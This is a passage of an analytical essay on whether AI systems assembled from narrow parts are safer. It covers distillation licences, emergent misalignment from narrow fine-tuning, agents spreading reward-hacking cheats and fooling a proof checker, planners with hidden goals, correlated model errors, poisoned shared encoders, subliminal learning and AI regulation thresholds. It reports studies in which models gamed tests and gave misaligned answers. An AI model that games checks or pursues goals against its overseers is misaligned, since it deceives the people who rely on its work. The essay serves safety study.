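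Contracts also limit what developers can do with a model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model's output to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this but required anyone who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' output to build competitors.

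These terms matter because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to make a specialist. A company that distils a general model into a small contract checker for its own lawyers probably isn't competing with the laboratory. A start-up that sells the same small model to other firms might be competing, especially if the laboratory also sells a contract-review tool. As laboratories move into more kinds of work, more specialists could count as competitors.

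In 2026 distillation became a subject of dispute between the US and Chinese governments. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation, which isn't illegal in itself, as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

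The dispute could affect even specialists that China's laboratories did not make, because so many developers build on those laboratories' open models. Among the ten makers of open models most used on OpenRouter, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot accounted for about 62% of tokens in the year to November 2025. If American laboratories prevent distillation, these three companies' next open models may improve more slowly. If Washington instead restricts the models, American developers may have to rebuild their specialists on another base model.

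## Whether systems of narrow parts are safer

Drexler wrote his 2019 report partly in answer to the fear that a single, very capable general AI, pursuing some goal in the world, would make plans that harm people and would resist correction. He proposed instead services that would each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. The safety case for a system of these services rests on four claims.

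1. A narrow part has limited knowledge and limited outputs.
2. People can test a limited part more thoroughly than a general one.
3. A system made of tested parts keeps the parts' limits.
4. People choose which parts to combine and what to use them for.

All four claims fit the people counter above the loading bay, which has no effect until somebody connects it to something else. They are harder to defend for a language model that checks contracts, and harder still for a team of AI agents, which plan, use tools and act with little human direction.

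### What a narrow part can know and do

Drexler argues that optimising an AI part for one task leaves out abilities the task doesn't need, much as optimising a car for racing makes it useless as a bus. Those abilities would take up memory and computing, so developers who try to save both will omit them. He also argues that a part can't pass on a fact that is missing from its training data and inputs and that it can't infer from what it has, whatever private code it uses to communicate. This holds even if nobody understands the network's weights.

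Outputs can be limited too. A chess position typically offers about 32 legal moves, so a chess engine's move carries about five bits of information, and a people counter that can return anything from 0 to 500 carries about nine. A 500-token message from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 8,300 bits, enough for a working computer program or a persuasive letter. A malevolent chess engine would have great trouble doing harm, partly because each move carries so little information and partly because only a game depends on it. But a network that can only answer yes or no is dangerous if a yes opens a valve at a chemical plant.

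The claim about knowledge is weaker because of how developers now make specialists. A contract checker built by adding an adapter to a general language model still contains all of that model's weights, along with whatever they encode about chemistry or hacking. Drexler's argument about cost assumes that developers must spend resources on each ability they add, but a ready-made base model already has extra abilities, and removing them takes work. A small model distilled for one task is closer to what he had in mind, since it has less capacity for anything else.

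Drexler's argument doesn't depend entirely on specialised models being ignorant, though. He points out that a good translation system needs to know a great deal about the world and still only translates. The safety of such a system depends on whether training has confined its behaviour to the task.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want. In some, it recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost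 no misaligned answers.

The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model stayed normal when the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

Emergent misalignment isn't limited to models trained on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced that result and then tested bad advice in other fields, using 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone buying specialised models, because a reviewer skimming the training data would notice advice never to see a doctor but could easily miss a plausible mistake about a dose.

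*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used financial advice that suggested things like putting emergency savings into volatile assets. To measure the effect, the researchers collected 1,000 answers to each of 56 open-ended questions and had another model score them all. A company checking an AI financial adviser would normally ask it about finance.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful examples caused broad misalignment in every model and field tested, while fine-tuning on sound examples rarely did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which answers would become misaligned. A buyer might eventually use such predictions to decide where to test.

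Attempts at prevention have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that when researchers blocked a pattern of internal activity associated with a misaligned character while training an adapter, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% and the model kept the coding skill it was being taught. But when researchers steered a different model away from such a pattern during full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. The second experiment used a small model trained on bad medical advice, with one training run per condition, so its result may not generalise, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a plausible fix works.

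Misalignment can also start without any bad examples. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) reports some of the same effect in an open replication at the UK AI Security Institute.

None of this matters much for a contract checker that can only list suspicious clauses by number. It could still miss a clause, but it cannot give malicious advice. The maker of a checker that instead writes free text for other programs to act on needs to test it on far more than contracts, and much of the expected saving in testing disappears.

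### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

Suppose a hospital has one service that reads patients' records but can't send anything outside the building, and another that sends email but can't access records. Each passes its tests. If someone connects the two, the combined system can email patients' records to strangers, although neither service has changed or broken its own rules.

When narrow parts are joined into a system, limits on their outputs hold more reliably than limits on their knowledge. In a fixed chain where only the last part affects the outside world, the system can do only what that part can do. If the last part can return only a number from 0 to 500, no earlier part can make it return text. Limits on knowledge are harder to maintain because information held by any part can reach the others. Making each part behave well by itself therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system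 will.

Drexler accepts that joined services could develop unintended behaviour like that of a single agent pursuing a goal, and he recommends research on how to avoid it. He also suggests monitoring which services a system calls. A system that organises food production has good reason to call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one that helps synthesise neurotoxins should set off an alarm. This would catch combinations that somebody had thought to worry about, but a call to the hospital's email service might not set off an alarm, because almost any system could reasonably make one.

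Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that combinations of limited agents could eventually amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to do any task that people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes and runs code to find trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. They argue that with enough agents and a good way of dividing up work, the group's abilities could become general while each agent stayed limited.

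Tests of individual agents would miss this. The change could also be sudden if somebody added a much better coordinating agent to an existing network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and keeping agent markets in closed environments where a person checks outputs before they affect the real world. They are describing a future network and worry most about one that nobody planned. They note that a developer who deliberately builds a modular system has the chance to include safeguards.

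That developer can also test the finished system, provided its structure doesn't change. A fixed chain of three services is one system to test. But if a planner can choose any three from a collection of 100, in any order and with repeats, there are a million possible chains, and the developer doesn't learn much about most of them by testing each of the 100 services.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

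*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that an agent's good behaviour when alone doesn't carry over to a group. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to get past the faulty test.

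In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents with the same model weights in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all of them appeared in the record as rejected. Even so, 34% of the agents who saw them cheated, since agents could still learn the method from a rejected cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When planted honest agents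 posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds.

Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test. Most used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show that this can happen, but they give little idea of how often it happens in ordinary work.

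The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one of a large group of agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the program that checked them. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs. The Lego forecast recommends this kind of library of reusable parts, which in this case helped to spread the fault. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how strongly such behaviour spreads, noting that in one incident agents were unlikely to find the message board that encouraged cheating unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

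The experiments all used language models general enough to read another agent's work and imitate it. A model that only counts people can't be corrupted by a bad example, because it has no way to receive one. The experiments therefore count against teams of agents that share a record, but hardly against a chain of small networks that pass numbers to each other.

One of Vaid's results supports Drexler's recommendation to separate performing a task from long-term memory. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so starting afresh removed most of the increase in this experiment.

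### Pressure to take people out

People can keep control of how a system combines its parts only if they don't have strong reasons to give that control away. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that they do. A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a person, as a map program does when it suggests a route. An agent AI acts by itself. Gwern's economic argument is that most customers want the result and not the advice, and that a person in the middle slows everything down. If a person takes up a share p of the total time, removing that person can make the process faster by a factor of up to

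1 / (1 − p)

In share trading, where a person might account for half of the delay, removing the person doubles the speed. In a design project where the AI works for a week and a person reviews the result for an hour, removing the review saves about 0.6% of the time. But if better AI cuts the week's work to an hour, the same review takes half of the total time, and the pressure to drop it is as strong as in share trading.

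The person's contribution may also shrink. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first the strong human players chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think about a question will usually learn more than one that can't. An agent can also behave as a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This comparison leaves out the harm from accidents, which is the main reason for preferring a tool. Gwern accepts that law and fear of disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but expects the pressure to build agents to continue.

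In reply to the economic argument, Drexler agreed that people will hand over fast decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares. But he thought that the quality of strategic decisions matters more than their speed, and that a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a choice of excellent options. Leaders generally like to keep their authority, and one in a hurry can pick an option in seconds or approve a strategy in advance that includes rapid responses.

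Software development has so far gone largely as Gwern expected, with agents now doing a lot of work that tools once only assisted with, but this is weak evidence about strategic decisions. A person's approval also means little if they can no longer judge the options, as Gwern thinks happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation. Drexler's answer would be to have other AI systems criticise the proposals and point out what the person should look at. This could work well, but it depends on the critics being independent of the system they criticise.

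### The part that plans

Even if people approve the important decisions, something has to break a job into steps and assign them to parts. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler at length, thought the old danger would return here. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single unified system.

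A service that could combine weak modules to do almost any new task would need to understand the world broadly and to carry out and monitor plans over long periods. If the service had goals of its own, it could use the harmless modules to pursue them. Ngo imagined a company whose chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company would have little reason to keep the executive, and might give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

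Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Drexler's sketch of an engineering design system works this way. One part talks to the customer, another turns the request into a technical specification, and others propose designs and test them against it, but none has the job of changing the world. Ngo answered that a system with divisions people can understand would probably lose to one that learned its own divisions. The self-driving companies' move to large, jointly trained networks fits that prediction, although Waymo kept some outputs that people can inspect.

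Dividing the planner has an advantage. If one service spends an hour writing a plan and another carries it out a step at a time, a person or a separate program can read the plan before the second service starts. But a time limit doesn't make the plan a good one. A planner with an hour to work out how to shorten a hospital's waiting list could propose turning away the patients who take longest to treat.

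In practice the planner is usually a general model. When researchers moved most of a home-automation system to small local models, they left planning and writing code to the large one. Drexler now expects large general models to do the coordinating too. How dangerous such a system is depends mostly on what the general model can do through the other parts. A planner that can only look up stock levels and count people is quite limited. Giving it a tool that runs any code it writes, with internet access, removes most of those limits, because it can then make the tools its designers left out.

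### Fixed pipelines and open-ended teams

The safety case is strongest for a fixed pipeline with restricted outputs. An insurer might use one network to find damage in photographs of cars and another to estimate the repair cost, then have ordinary software pay claims of up to $2,000 and send anything larger to a person. No input can make this system pay $50,000 on a claim by itself, and the insurer can test the exact arrangement it will use. Losses could still be large, since a fault that led the system to pay 10,000 bad claims before anyone noticed could cost $20 million. But the insurer can calculate that figure in advance and choose a lower limit, or have the system stop after a certain number of payments in a day.

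Suppose the insurer replaces the pipeline with a team of agents that can write to customers, search the internet, call in other agents and learn from a shared record of past claims. The damage detector may be the same network with the same excellent test results, but those results are now very weak evidence of how safe the system is, because most of the possible failures are in the messages between agents and in the planner's choices. The insurer could recover part of the safety case by clearing the agents' memory between claims, fixing the list of tools and keeping the payment limit in ordinary software that no agent can change.

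Ngo granted that a very capable system of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with an open-ended goal. His remaining objection was that somebody would eventually build the agent anyway. Drexler concedes in his report that good AI services would make this easier, because they could help people develop a dangerous agent.

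## Shared flaws, and who answers for an assembled system

If rival insurers build their claims pipelines on the same encoder, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once. An insurer can miss this shared risk even if it tests its own pipeline thoroughly.

### Ten services and one encoder

Suppose ten services each fail on 1% of cases. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same case is

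0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

or once in a hundred billion billion cases. If every failure comes from a fault in one shared encoder, all ten fail together once in 100 cases. Each service has the same 1% failure rate either way, so nobody could tell the two situations apart by testing the services one at a time.

Even if the encoder causes only a tenth of each service's failures and the rest are independent, all ten services fail together about once in 1,000 cases.

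Joint failures do the most harm when one service is meant to catch another's mistakes, or when a person needs only one of the ten services to work. When one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, they can apply elsewhere, but this doesn't help if the other employers use the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and show that it can also leave employers worse off when they compete for the same candidates.

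Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to systems that only share parts, such as training data or a pretrained model. Their concern was that the same people would get a bad result from every system they deal with. They measured this with

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if failures were independent)

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly refuse 1%. If the actual figure is 4%, then H, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate, is 4.

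In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data usually raised H, while sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. With both images and text, a frozen encoder with simple heads gave a higher H than fine-tuned copies of the same encoder. This counts against the version of the Lego forecast that needs the least training. But on the image tasks, which were to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, networks trained from scratch had the highest H. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these networks all learned the quirks of the same small set of faces. A shared encoder can apparently reduce shared mistakes when the alternative is to train every model from scratch on the same few examples.

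*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. Some of the excluded 20% were presumably poor candidates, so not all of these exclusions were errors, but using different models clearly got more people an interview.

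The total harm may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss of overall welfare in one theoretical hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. But overall welfare can remain high even when the same few people lose every time.

### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from several makers protects against shared flaws less than the number of makers suggests. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of language models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. In one public set of results covering 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

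Other tests have found similar overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

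k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

Checking models in pairs can also understate the risk that they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A calculation based on how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. Some of these shared failures could come from errors in the answer key or the automatic marking. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

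Many companies use one model to check another. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a model and its checker each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. A checker from a different family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. A checker from the same family with half the error rate would reduce it to 6.3%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

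Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared errors in 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A buyer who wants a reliable checker should consider its accuracy before its family.

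Almost all of these measurements come from general models, so a world that relies on a few such models has the same problem, and the problem could easily be worse there. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By Kohli's formula, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

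An ecosystem of specialists would do better only if the specialists were built on several encoders or base models trained separately by different people, and training is expensive enough to favour having only a few. Even specialists with different encoders may have been trained on the same general model's answers and copied its mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

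The strongest doubt about these figures is that models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two of the datasets that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for how hard each question was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and they point out that a blind spot common to all the models would therefore look like a hard question.

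Kohli's study avoids this problem because it measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. Measured this way, difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. I also think the cause makes little difference to someone who needs a backup, because ten services that all fail on the hard cases can't back each other up on those cases.

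Some published figures do overstate how much models share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors (forecast minus outcome) of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But if three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they all show the same large error, so some of this correlation comes from chance rather than shared flaws.

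### Faults that pass between related models

Someone who tampers with a shared encoder can affect every task model built on it, because each one receives only the encoder's output. A company that trains a task model may not notice the tampering, since the encoder can behave normally on all of the company's test cases. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) studied a related weakness that requires no tampering. Images altered to mislead a pretrained encoder also misled systems that used it on other collections of images, though the success rate varied widely between encoders.

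A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that shows no obvious sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

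Cloud and colleagues found that this needed a teacher and student with the same base model, and offered a mathematical reason. In its simplest form, let Δ be the small change that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J(x) describe how the base model's output for an input x responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about J(x)Δ. A student that starts from the base model and takes a small step towards copying that output changes its weights by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

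Δ · ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

This quantity is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or does not move, whether x is a question about owls or a list of numbers. A student with a different base model has a different J(x), so the overlap is no longer guaranteed.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a teacher and student model must have in common for the student to pick up the teacher's preference for an animal. They counted a student as affected if it gave that animal a higher probability than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

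| Teacher and student | Students affected | Typical rise among those affected (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is possible, but much rarer and weaker than between related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two model families in either direction.

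Abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student built on the same base model was then trained on those answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points, and by about 33 in a second version of the experiment. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its comparison model's 9.3%.

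Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is a fragile product of low-rank adapters. They found that it often vanished when the student's standing instructions differed from those in its training. Feng, Springer and colleagues agree that small adapters strengthen the effect. After learning from a cat-loving teacher's numbers, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned. But they also got strong transfer from larger adapters by adding more data or penalising large weight changes, so small adapters can't be the whole explanation.

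The dispute changes little for makers of specialists, because so many of them use low-rank adapters. A company that uses one specialist to write training data for another on the same base model could pass on a bad trait, perhaps one the first specialist picked up from narrow fine-tuning, and reading the data might not reveal it. Using a model from another family to write the data would avoid most of the risk. The main experiments involve harmless preferences for animals, so they provide little evidence of how often anything dangerous would spread.

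### One audit and one repair

A shared part also has a large safety advantage because people can examine it once and repair it for everybody. Suppose a thorough audit of an encoder costs $500,000. If 1,000 companies use the same encoder, they can split that cost at $500 each, but if each company trained its own, equally thorough audits would cost $500 million in total, and most companies would skip them.

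The benefit depends on users taking the repaired version. If 600 of the 1,000 companies put off the update, they stay exposed, and attackers may learn from the repair announcement where to look. Many would have a reason to wait, because an incompatible version means retraining every model built on the encoder. A map like LinkedIn's would avoid the retraining, but a good approximation of the old embeddings might also bring back the flaw. A supplier could help by releasing urgent repairs separately from general improvements and by changing the representations as little as possible.

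A buyer with a limited budget may have to choose between adding a second encoder and auditing the first more thoroughly. If two encoders each fail on 1% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both fail on about one case in 250. An audit that halved the first encoder's failure rate would reduce its failures to one case in 200. The correlation figure comes from language models and may differ for encoders, but the two options could easily be worth about the same.

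### Duties along the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who has placed such a model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must document it for regulators, tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are usually exempt from the first two duties. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

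As a rough test, the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or pictures or video from text. PYMNTS reports that a speech transcriber trained with as much computing doesn't count, because its task is too narrow.

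An image encoder such as DINOv3 generates nothing, so it probably falls outside these duties even if a thousand products depend on it. The test isn't absolute, so the Commission could still decide that a particular encoder is general enough. But the rules fit large language models much better than they fit the shared encoders in the Lego forecast.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must test it, including with simulated attacks. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

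A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Hardly any adapter makers will reach this level. Even in *FlexOlmo*, each data owner trained on only a twentieth as many tokens as were used for the public model.

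The base model's maker must inform the company that adapts it for a specialised task. But if that company only lightly fine-tunes the model, the rules for general-purpose models don't require it to inform the next buyer. A hospital could therefore buy two specialised models to check each other without learning that both came from the same base model.

Two American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers above the same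 revenue figure, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

The EU also regulates AI systems by their use, and it changed these "high-risk" rules in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the rules for uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component too. A function that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as one, provided its failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

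### Fifty parts below the threshold

Suppose a company builds a system from 50 language models, each from a different maker and trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and adds a small router. Training all the models took 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Threshold | One model (4 × 10²⁴) | All 50 added together (2 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (10²³) | Above | Above |
| EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | Below | Above |
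| California and New York (10²⁶) | Below | Above |

These laws apply the thresholds to individual models and do not clearly require adding up the separate models in a system. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run, and the assembled system never had one. Each of the 50 makers must therefore provide the basic documents for its own model, but none has to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates its model. The assembler has trained only a router, so it isn't a provider of a general-purpose model.

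Whether anyone must assess the whole system depends on its use. If the company sells it in the EU for screening job applicants, it will have to assess the complete system from December 2027, regardless of how little computing went into the parts. The Commission's draft guidance, as Mayer Brown describes it, extends this duty to a provider that presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. If the company sells the system only for writing software, these rules don't require anyone to test what the 50 models can do together. A court might still make the company pay for harm afterwards, but that protects people less than testing beforehand.

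The result can also depend on who did the training. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 12 specialists made from it took another 5 × 10²³ each, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the base model's maker trained all 12, or had others do it on its behalf, the Commission would treat the work as part of the same model's lifecycle, which could take it over the systemic-risk threshold. If 12 other companies each trained one, the weights could be identical, but none of the companies would come near a third of the original model's compute, and nobody would cross any threshold.

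It would make more sense to test what the whole system can do than to add up the computing of every part. Fifty image classifiers might have an enormous total and still only label pictures, while a single planner below the threshold could be dangerous with the right tools. The duty to test would best fall to whoever sells the system under their own name, since they choose the parts and can try them together. The EU guidelines, as Freshfields describes them, offer a partial precedent by usually treating the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of a model that its members develop jointly.

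This works for a fixed set of parts, but much less well when an agent picks other agents in the middle of a job, because nobody has chosen the combination in advance. The maker of the planning model could test it with a wide range of tools, but not with every agent it might work with. The operator of a marketplace can see which agents are working together but didn't build any of them. A law for such systems would probably have to give duties to both the maker and the operator.
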